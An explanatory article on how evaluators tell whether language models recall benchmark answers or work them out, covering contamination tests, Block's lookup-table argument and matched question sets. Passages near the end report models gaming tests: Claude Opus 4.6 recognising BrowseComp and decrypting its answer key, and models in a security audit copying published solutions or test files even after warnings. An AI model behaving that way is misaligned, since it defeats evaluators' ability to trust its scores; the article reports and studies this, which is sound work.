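# Testing whether AI systems recall answers or work them out: new, altered and follow-up questions

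## What separates a recalled answer from a worked-out one

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. With further training, it can answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write software. Evaluators measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right.

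A test score does not show how the model got its right answers. The model may have seen the question and its answer in its training text, found the answer during the test (for example, with a search tool), or worked it out from what the question states. People tend to expect a model with a high score to do as well on the next question of the same sort, and that prediction is much safer if the model worked its answers out.

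Evaluators therefore check what a model had access to, ask it new questions, alter familiar ones, challenge its answers and ask it to explain them. Jailbreaking, the attempt to make a model break its safety rules, is a separate subject.

### Why one correct answer proves so little

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, discuss two very different benchmark questions. One comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. It asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who had never heard the term could not derive it from the question. The other comes from a logic benchmark called LogiQA. It describes a study in which a special programme for children aged three to five improved their chances at school, and asks for the flaw in a proposal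 to extend the programme to all children on that ground. The answer is that many of the children in the study had already received some other education, and to choose it the reader has to consider what the argument takes for granted.

A model can answer the fallacy question only by recall, which is legitimate. The question about the study seems to require reasoning, but a model could also answer it by recall if the question and its answer key appeared in the training text, and the score would not show the difference. Evaluators call this contamination, which means the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data or in anything the model can reach during the test.

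Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out extended working before they answer. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to judge those written steps as well as the final answer. This gives evaluators more to examine, but it still does not establish whether the model worked out the answer, because published solutions also contain steps, and a model can recall them together with the result.

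### Three things a model can recall

A recalled answer is one that the model reproduces from its training data. The model may reproduce exact text, a stored answer or a solution method, and each type of recall fails on a different kind of test.

Recall of exact text is the narrowest kind. The model continues a passage from its training data word for word, or nearly so, and a small change of wording can make it fail. Nwadike and colleagues use the word "memorization" only for this case.

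A model can recall a stored answer even when the question is reworded. If it has often read that the answer to a certain puzzle is 12, it can answer 12 however the puzzle is phrased. But it may recall a fact in only one direction, which researchers call the reversal curse. The model correctly answers a question that gives one part of the fact and asks for the other, then fails when the question is reversed.

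A recalled method is harder to detect than a recalled answer. A model that has seen thousands of problems of one type applies the usual steps to new numbers without checking that the steps fit. It will then correctly answer many questions that aren't in its training data. People also rely on recalled methods, and an accountant would work too slowly if they had to rethink compound interest for every client. The method fails when a problem resembles the familiar type but needs different steps.

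The opposite of all three is an adaptive answer, which changes when, and only when, the question changes in a way that matters.

### Two kinds of edit, and what they predict

An evaluator can apply that definition as a test by making a stated change to a question, which produces a variant. An answer-preserving change alters the wording, the format or an irrelevant detail but not the correct answer. The term also covers changes that only put new numbers through the same method, even though the final figure changes. An answer-changing change is a small edit that makes the original answer or method wrong.

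| Change to the question | A system that recalls | A system that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving | Stays right if what it has stored survives the edit; otherwise fails, although the problem is no harder | Stays right |
| Answer-changing | Gives the old answer, or the result of the old method, and is wrong | Changes its answer and is right |

In a simple word problem, a tap fills an empty 60-litre tank at 5 litres a minute, and the solver has to work out how many minutes this takes. The answer is 60 divided by 5, or 12. An evaluator could write three variants of this problem. The first changes the tank to a drum with a green lid and keeps the figures. The second has a 90-litre tank and a tap that delivers 6 litres a minute. The third keeps the original tank and tap but adds a crack in the tank's base that lets out 2 litres a minute, so the tank gains only 3 litres a minute and takes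 20 minutes to fill.

| Version | Right answer | Recalls exact text | Recalls the answer | Recalls the method | Adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reworded, green lid | 12 | Unreliable | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 90 litres at 6 a minute | 15 | 12 or unreliable | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Original with a leak | 20 | 12 or unreliable | 12 | 12 | 20 |

All four systems look alike on the original question. Rewording it exposes only the system that depends on exact text. Changing the numbers also exposes the system that stored the answer. A system that always divides volume by flow passes both variants and fails only when the tank leaks. An evaluator who changes names and numbers and sees no drop in the score can therefore rule out reliance on exact text or a stored answer, but not the use of a fixed procedure.

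The leaking tank is not enough on its own either, because a system that changed its answer whenever the wording changed would sometimes get it right. That system would also change its answer because of the green lid, so the evaluator needs both kinds of edit to tell adaptation from instability.

Some wrong answers to the leaking tank question are also stronger evidence of recall than others. A reply of 12 suggests recall because it is a remembered-answer error, meaning an answer that is wrong for the variant but right for the original. A reply of 30 (60 divided by 2) looks more like confusion about the two rates.

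The procedure has a gap, because leaking tanks are an old schoolbook exercise and a model may have stored the method for them too, which is to subtract the leak from the inflow and divide the tank's volume by the result. The evaluator can respond by moving the crack halfway up the side, so that water escapes only from the upper half. The lower 30 litres then take 6 minutes and the upper 30 take 10, so the answer is 16 minutes. But a model could have stored that method as well, and the same objection applies to each further change. Philosophers were asking whether a large enough store could contain a method for every such change long before language models existed.

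### Turing's oral examination

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person through typed messages and tries to tell which is which. The passage that bears on recall comes later in the paper, in Turing's reply to an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it.

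Turing answered that examiners already deal with this problem in people by holding a viva voce, an oral examination, to discover whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined one for a poet whose sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet replies that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which does scan, so the poet needs a new reason and says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

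Changing spring to winter is effectively an answer-changing edit, because it removes the reason the first reply depended on and leaves almost everything else the same.

Turing concluded only that Jefferson would no longer call a machine "an easy contrivance" if its answers were as satisfactory and sustained as these. He took that phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on from time to time. He did not try to prove that no contrivance could pass the examination.

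### Block's stored-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that relies on a list of every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and only so many can be typed in an hour. Programmers compile it, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as somebody's Aunt Bertha, would say.

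When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Such a machine would give 12 for the sound tank, 20 for the one that leaks at the base and 16 for the one with the crack halfway up, because the programmers had provided for each. It would also get through Turing's viva. In Block's judgement it has "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument runs as follows:

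1. On the view that he attacks, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored conversations could have that capacity.
3. That machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
5. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

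Block supports the third step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the two are really playing each other. Once we know this, Jones's results stop being evidence of his ability. The lookup machine repeats its programmers' answers in the same way, so if it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. But Block says that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

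The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the last step in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its inner processes.

Most objections, though, are to the second step. Block himself raises the problem of scale. He uses estimates of about 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that one logically possible counterexample defeats such a claim whether or not anyone could build it.

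The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that reply as a matter of logic. He then asks how long a table that could physically exist would last under questioning. The storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a table of a given size can cover only a conversation whose length is the logarithm of that size:

length of conversation in bits ≈ log₂(storage in bits)

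Shieber estimates that the universe could hold at most about 10^184 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, which sets the limit at 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the limit is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the limit would be about 800 words, or under five minutes.

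He later shortened the estimate in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). A store of memorized answers the size of the universe would last for about 37 seconds of conversation, or 27 after allowing for the time signals need to cross it. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than 6 seconds.

A table could still go undetected in any particular minute of conversation, since the questioner might happen to ask only what it covers. Shieber deals with this by sampling. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible lines of questioning, and the questioner picks *k* of them at random. The chance that the machine handles at least three quarters of the sample is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 draws and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

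The arithmetic of Block's table helps evaluators see when recall takes little storage and when it takes a great deal, even though nobody thinks that a language model is such a table. Storage for a fixed list of questions grows only in proportion to the list, so the answers to a thousand published benchmark questions take up very little room, while storage for everything an examiner might ask grows exponentially. Shieber's argument therefore works only if the questioner chooses freely and the machine has no advance knowledge of the choice. When the questioner stays within a line of conversation that the builders have prepared for, Shieber calls the result a "cooked demo", which can look convincing but shows nothing about general capacity. A published benchmark is open to the same doubt, even if nobody intended to cheat.

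The argument rules out only pure lookup, a limit that matters more for language models than for tables. A system could still combine a moderate store of answers with some general rules and shortcuts, and Block himself suggested such a hybrid as a more practical way to match ordinary human conversation.

### Do recall and reasoning differ in kind or in degree?

Block's machine makes the difference look absolute. People thought out its stored replies before the interrogator typed a word, and the question never reaches those people. Someone who works out an answer starts from the question. More storage would not make the machine work out answers, since the purpose of the store is to make working them out unnecessary.

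Nwadike and colleagues state this position more precisely. They define reasoning as a search in which the result of each step determines the next, and which stops only when the current state meets a condition set by the problem. The number of steps cannot be fixed in advance, and retrieval does not involve this kind of loop. According to theoretical work they cite, a single pass through a transformer, the design behind most current language models, cannot in general carry out a computation whose depth has to grow with the input. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit because each step can build on the last. If this is right, a model cannot solve some problems in one pass unless it has already stored something close to the answer, and the distinction between retrieval and reasoning reflects a real difference in computation.

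The best case for a difference of degree begins with Block's own table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table could be generated automatically instead of being written by clever programmers. Suppose that cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then work out that program's reply to every possible input and store the replies in a table. Programmers routinely replace calculations with stored results in this way to save time. McDermott argues that we should grant the optimised program whatever mental states we grant the original, so nobody can dismiss the table as trivial. The conversion could also happen one calculation at a time, with no obvious point at which reasoning ends and recall begins. A defender of Block would answer that the reasoning took place during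 the conversion and that the table only replays it. That seems a fair answer for the finished table, but it helps less with a half-converted program, which is closer to what an evaluator will meet.

An example from Nwadike and colleagues also suggests that the difference is one of degree, although they favour a sharp distinction. They compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to work through the next problem step by step, while the second may solve it by something like "muscle memory". The problem is the same in both cases, and the example doesn't specify how many earlier problems a model must see before one process replaces the other.

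There is some experimental evidence that a single model can both recall answers and work them out. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of which write out their working. They cut the working off at various points and made the model answer at once. With no working to go on, the largest model still got about a fifth of a set of grade-school problems right at the first attempt in languages such as English, and its accuracy rose steadily as more of the working was left in. On competition problems, the early correct answers almost disappeared. For the smallest model in English, a measure of correct answers reached before they appear in the working fell from 0.38 on the school problems to 0.03 on the competition ones.

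An early correct answer could come from memory or from computation inside the network that the model doesn't write out. Liu and colleagues tested for both and found partial memorisation alongside what they take to be real computation. Some memorisation is expected, because the school problems are derived from GSM8K, a public benchmark from 2021. The models are far smaller than today's leading systems, which may combine memory and computation in different proportions.

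Block may well be right about his machine, but his argument may still be a poor guide to test results, because it compares a system that only looks things up with one that thinks. A language model has stored a great deal and also computes, in proportions that vary with the question. An evaluator therefore does better to ask how much a familiar question can be changed before the model's answers no longer fit the changed version.

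## Checking whether the model had access to the answers

Before altering a question, an evaluator needs to know whether the model could have seen it before. The training data would show this, but most developers keep it private. Evaluators therefore also search the web for the question, ask the model to complete it, or look at the probability the model assigns to its text. If the model can browse or open files, they also have to check what it found during the test.

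### Searching the training data

An evaluator who has access to the training data can search it for the test questions. The usual method breaks each question into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and looks for the same runs in the training text. The evaluator chooses how long the runs are and how many must match. Short runs turn up in everyday prose, while long ones miss copies with a few words changed.

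A match can also be a false alarm. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test that uses passages from Wikipedia. Almost any model's training data will contain the passages, whether or not it contains the questions.

Rewording causes most of the misses. Suppose a test question reads: "A tap fills an empty 60-litre tank at 5 litres a minute. How many minutes does this take?" The question has 18 words, which make 11 overlapping runs of eight. The training data might contain this version: "Water runs into a drum that holds 60 litres. If 5 litres arrive every minute, when is the drum full?" The two versions share no run longer than two words, so the search finds nothing. But a model that has stored the answer to the training version may well give it for the test question.

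Something similar happened with Soofi S, an open model for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) described its training before anyone had noticed a problem. According to the technology news site The Decoder (2026), version 3.0 of the report, published that July, documents contamination that outsiders had found in the training data. One training set was supposed to contain only reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, to teach the model how tests are laid out. It also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, in English and in machine-translated German. The developers said this happened because GPQA lacks the usual split between practice and test questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A search for exact English wording would have been unlikely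 to find the German copies. Outsiders could find the contamination only because the developers had disclosed the training data.

An evaluator can search by meaning instead, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. This catches rewordings, but it also makes it harder to decide what counts as contamination. A training set may contain thousands of tank problems, none of them a copy of the test question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies this in Olmo 3, a model with open training data, and finds material that works like extra samples from major reasoning benchmarks. Training on such material can raise the score on the benchmark it resembles without a matching gain elsewhere, which the paper calls "shallow generalization".

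### Searching the web for the questions

When the training data is closed, the evaluator can at least find out whether the questions are public. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects. They entered the first 150 characters of each question into a search service and collected the snippets from the top five results. They counted a question as contaminated if the snippets contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. By this rule, 71 questions (13.8%) were contaminated. The rates for individual subjects are much less reliable because each is based on only nine questions. The highest rate, 66.7% for philosophy, represents six questions.

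A web search requires no access to the model, so it can't show that the model trained on the pages it finds. A page may have appeared after training ended, or the developer may have filtered it out. The search also misses reworded copies and anything the search service hasn't indexed. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds about 4 percentage points to MMLU scores, but they assumed the size of the effect, multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed 0.4.

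A second experiment tested for a real effect with 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote two new versions of each question: a paraphrase, and an indirect version that described the key people or things instead of naming them. Six models answered all three versions: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the originals to 68.8% on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

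Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the fall in accuracy to reliance on familiar wording. That may be part of the cause, but an indirect question is also harder, because the model first has to identify what the description refers to. If contamination caused the fall, accuracy should drop further on questions with copies online than on questions without. The experiment can't test this because it left out every question from the web search.

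The authors compare subjects instead, and note that scores in law and ethics fell furthest, by 19.8 points each. With about 17 questions per subject, a drop of that size is three or four questions per model. The results by subject also imply an average of 66.0% on the originals, not 61.5%, and the authors don't explain the difference.

DeepSeek-R1, which always writes out its working, scored only 29.2% on the original questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The authors interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation. It seems more likely to me that their software misread the model's answers than that a strong reasoning model was close to guessing.

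 The paper gives no reasoning-mode setting for Qwen3-235B, which can run with or without it.

### Asking the model to complete the question

A model that has stored the exact text of a question can often finish it from the opening words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this to investigate a strange result. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved on mathematics benchmarks even when its training rewarded answers at random. The test needs only the ability to send the model text and read what comes back:

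1. Cut each problem after the first 80%, 60% or 40% of its text.
2. Give the model that part to continue, as plain text and not as a chat message.
3. Count how often the continuation matches the missing part exactly.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the correct answer to the problem.
5. Repeat the test with newer problems and with a different model.

One problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect *n*th power, and then the correct answer, 7. The opening gives no hint of 2^24. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question, about divisors.

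The table shows the percentage of problems that two models completed exactly. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveMathBench is a newer set of math problems, of which the table uses the May 2025 version.

| Problems | Model | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 (500) | Llama3.1-8B | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
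| AIME 2024 (30) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | Llama3.1-8B | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | Llama3.1-8B | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (100) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (100) | Llama3.1-8B | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 and answered 268 correctly. Llama completed 19 and answered 12 correctly. On LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none of the 100 problems and answered two correctly. The two AIME sets are the most comparable, because they come from the same competition a year apart. Qwen completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

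The 80% column shows how false alarms arise. Given most of the text, Qwen completed five of the 2025 problems and Llama completed three. Competition problems often end with a stock request such as "find m + n", which a model can guess. An evaluator should therefore cut each question off early and compare the result with the result on questions the model can't have seen.

The completion test is more likely to miss earlier exposure in chat models, which are the models most people use. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3, the next generation, by showing it 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the problems, but Qwen3-8B, the same model after further training to answer users, completed only 5.8%. The further training made the model less likely to continue a text word for word, although the benchmark was still part of what it had read. A low completion rate from a chat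 model is therefore weak evidence that the questions are new to it.

A model that completes a question perfectly may still not recall the answer, since it could restore the question and then solve it. To investigate this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, but random rewards brought no reliable gain, although they had raised its score on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve stored answers on MATH-500.

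The completion results make this plausible, but the researchers also show that some of the gain on MATH-500 has a simpler cause. Before the extra training, the model scored 50.6% when the questions came in a chat format and 72.2% when they came as plain text, so it could improve considerably just by getting used to the format. Long sums also differ from competition problems in ways other than being new.

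Reddy M and Karmakar used a related test that suits chat models. They hid one wrong option in each of their 513 MMLU questions, told the model which option was right and asked for the hidden text. In a second version, they hid a long word in the question. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of questions.

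That figure is far too high to treat as a contamination rate, because a person who has never seen a question can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and wrong options tend to resemble one another. The authors compare their results with random guessing, but newly written questions in the same style would be a fairer comparison. Exact reproduction of a wrong option, which averaged 14.2%, is harder to explain as guessing.

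### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Benchmarks are usually published online as files with the questions in a fixed order. If that order carries no meaning, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. Oren and colleagues built a statistical test on this principle. The evaluator doesn't need the training data, but does need log probabilities, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. Many commercial services don't supply these for text that the user provides.

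In the simplest version, the evaluator joins all the questions into one text, measures its log probability, then shuffles the questions *m* times and measures each shuffled text:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model gives none of 99 shuffled orders a higher probability than the published order, *p* is 0.01. A model that was not trained on the file would produce a result that extreme in about 1 of 100 tests.

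Reaching very small values of *p* this way would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a cheaper version. They divide the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle only within each block. For each block they calculate:

s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

If the model hasn't seen the file, the values of *s* should average about zero. A standard statistical test, the t-test, then shows whether their average is too far above zero to be due to chance.

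To find out what the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with ten test sets, each copied between 1 and 100 times. With ten or more copies, *p* fell below one in ten billion. The test missed all three sets that appeared only once, and further trials put the detection limit at about four copies. Developers who remove duplicates from their training data may therefore also remove the evidence the test needs. A single copy may matter less, though, since earlier work they cite found that it barely affects scores. The test also misses reworded questions and can't identify which questions in a file the model has memorised.

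The test can raise false alarms when the order of questions in a file carries meaning, for instance because the questions are numbered or similar ones are grouped together. Oren and colleagues guarded against this by running the test on models that could not have seen the benchmarks. They dropped 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test raised an alarm for such a model.

They found little evidence of contamination in the public models they examined, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, neither of which has a reasoning mode. The lowest *p*-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. They treat that result as borderline because they ran nearly 40 tests, which made a low value more likely to occur by chance.

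*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of language models across many languages, applied the same test to models with 7 billion parameters and found signs that all but one had seen the test data. Some of these results may be false positives. One of the test sets, XQUAD, has several questions about each passage, and a model can predict a file that keeps those questions together more easily than a shuffled one, even if it has never seen the file.

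### Measuring how predictable a question is

Membership tests estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. They also use log probabilities, but can be applied to one question at a time. Training makes a model give higher probability to the text it trains on, so a question with unusually high probability may have been in the training data.

Deciding whether a question is unusually predictable is difficult. Short questions in plain language are predictable even when the model wasn't trained on them, and training on a long question full of rare names may not make it predictable. Evaluators therefore need something to compare the question with. One method that Oren and colleagues describe measures how well the model predicts the question and random sequences, then ranks the question among them. The test raises a false alarm if the random sequences are less natural than the question.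 If the question appeared only once in the training data, the difference may be too small to detect. Oren and colleagues regard these tests as useful hints but not proof of contamination, because nobody can calculate their false alarm rate.

An evaluator without access to log probabilities can ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. Reddy M and Karmakar describe methods that treat very uniform answers as a sign of memorisation. But a model may also answer an easy question the same way every time because it can reliably work it out.

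### Tracing an answer to training documents

Unlike these checks, which concern the questions, tracing starts from the model's answer and estimates which training documents made that answer more likely. It requires the training data, the model's internal parameters and a lot of computing, so it is mostly available to developers and to researchers who work with fully open models.

For the tank problem, a trace might lead to a page with the same problem and the answer 12, which would suggest a stored answer. If it led instead to pages that work through other filling problems with different numbers, the model would have learned a procedure from its training data, which no overlap search would reveal. Wu and colleagues could only infer what Qwen had learned from. Its answers to half-finished questions came with orderly working and even program code, so they suspected that its training data included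 published solutions.

A trace would still not show whether the model checked that the procedure fitted the question. The trace is also an estimate, and many documents may each contribute a little. If researchers can search only part of the training data, they may miss the most important document.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In software tests, the stored answer may be a bug fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives the model a report of a real bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests then check the model's own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found contamination in this benchmark, partly through mistakes in the benchmark itself.

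At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that lacked them would fail.

A pass on such a task is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task didn't ask for. The model named the parameter in its written reasoning and gave the approximate software version that had introduced it.

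OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI chose these three to exclude reasoning models. GPT-5 had the official repair and 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) rated the responses, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

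All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or repairs. Gemini supplied the exact change to a username rule when given only the task's ID and a request for the full text. The Claude example is weaker evidence because Claude quoted lines that the repair deleted. Those lines were already in the project's public code, so the model could have learned them without seeing the repair.

OpenAI's audit gives examples but no overall rate, so it doesn't show how much of any model's score came from recall. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark anyway, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which showed fewer signs of contamination, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

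### Answers found during the test

A model can also find an answer during the test, even if that answer was never in its training data. Whether it can do so depends on the harness, the software that gives the model the questions, manages its context and tools, and collects its answers. The evaluator can often block internet access, but not in tests that require it, such as BrowseComp, which measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web.

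Anthropic checked how Claude Opus 4.6 reached its answers to BrowseComp's 1,266 problems. According to a summary of its account, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, 11 answers came from the benchmark's own materials. Most of the leaks were ordinary, such as papers and blog posts that discussed the questions.

In two cases, the model wrote in its working that the question might come from a test, then identified BrowseComp by name. BrowseComp's developers had encrypted the answers, but The Decoder reports that the method and password were in public code. The model wrote a program to decrypt the answers and, when its web tool couldn't read the file, downloaded another copy from Hugging Face.

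Anthropic then blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 problems. Claude Opus 4.6 still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to its system card, a document that describes the model and its tests. Anthropic also found 11 such answers from the related model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only five were still right in the second run, and that model's score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

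Running the problem again with the leak removed tests whether the model needed the answer it had found, which can't be determined from a log of its searches. One repeat is a small sample, though, since a model can fail by chance on a problem it would usually solve.

Leaks can affect scores far more than this. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 published computer-security exercises. The models had web search, and the initial instructions didn't forbid looking up solutions. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when Kouremetis excluded passes in which a model had looked for a published solution or taken the answer from the test's own files. Kouremetis didn't rerun the exercises, so the lower figure may leave out some that the models could have solved unaided.

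He then told the models not to do this, and in a stricter version warned them that they would automatically fail if they did. Under the strict warning, the share of attempts that broke the rules fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by breaking the rules, and the remaining violations involved fewer web searches and more use of the test's own files and software, proportionally. Evaluators who want to rule this out have to remove the access as well as forbid its use.

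## Testing on new questions of matched difficulty

Contamination checks can show that a model probably saw a question, but they rarely show how much of its score comes from having seen it. A more direct test is to write new questions that closely resemble the originals and that the model can't have seen. If the model does worse on the new questions, and they are no harder, something about the originals was helping it.

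### Building a matched set

Most of the work goes into making sure that the new questions really are no harder. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write down the old test's specification: its subject, format, number of solution steps and type of answer.
2. Ask people to write new questions to that specification. They shouldn't paraphrase old questions or use a language model, which might reproduce questions from its training data.
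3. Ask other people to solve each question without seeing the intended answer, and discard any question on which the two answers differ.
4. Give both sets to the same kind of people under the same time limit, and compare how many questions they solve. Compare the length of the solutions too.
5. Date every question, and check that the date falls after the model's training cutoff, the point at which its training data ends.
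6. Run the model on both sets with the same harness and subtract the new score from the old one.
7. Keep the new set private so that it stays new.

Training data can include text from after the stated cutoff, because developers usually give one date for the main body of training text and later rounds of training can add newer material. A recent question is therefore safer to use if it is also unpublished.

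A matched set shows when a model relies on exact text or stored answers, but not when it recalls a method, because the writers try to write new questions that need the same steps as the old ones.

### GSM1k, a copy of a school arithmetic test

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a set of problems matched to GSM8K, the public benchmark of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models.

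Scale's annotators looked at three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps, then wrote a new problem that took the same number. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would earn him $24. The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. A second group solved them independently, and Scale kept the 1,419 for which the two answers agreed. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The new problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and large numbers can cause language models to make errors, so the researchers dropped more problems until the sizes matched as closely as possible, which left 1,205.

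They then checked the match in three ways. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others did as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, solving an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new set is, if anything, slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K was published scored about the same on both sets.

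The last check is weak because one of the two models was GPT-2, whose largest version got less than 1% right on either set and so could hardly have shown a difference. The timed test is also small, at about four problems per person. A better safeguard is to compare models that did equally well on the old set, since harder questions should lower their scores by about the same amount. Phi-3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both scored about 79% on GSM8K. On GSM1k, Phi-3-mini scored 4.0 points lower and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.9 points lower.

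The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of some of the models. A negative gap means the model did better on the new questions.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
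| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
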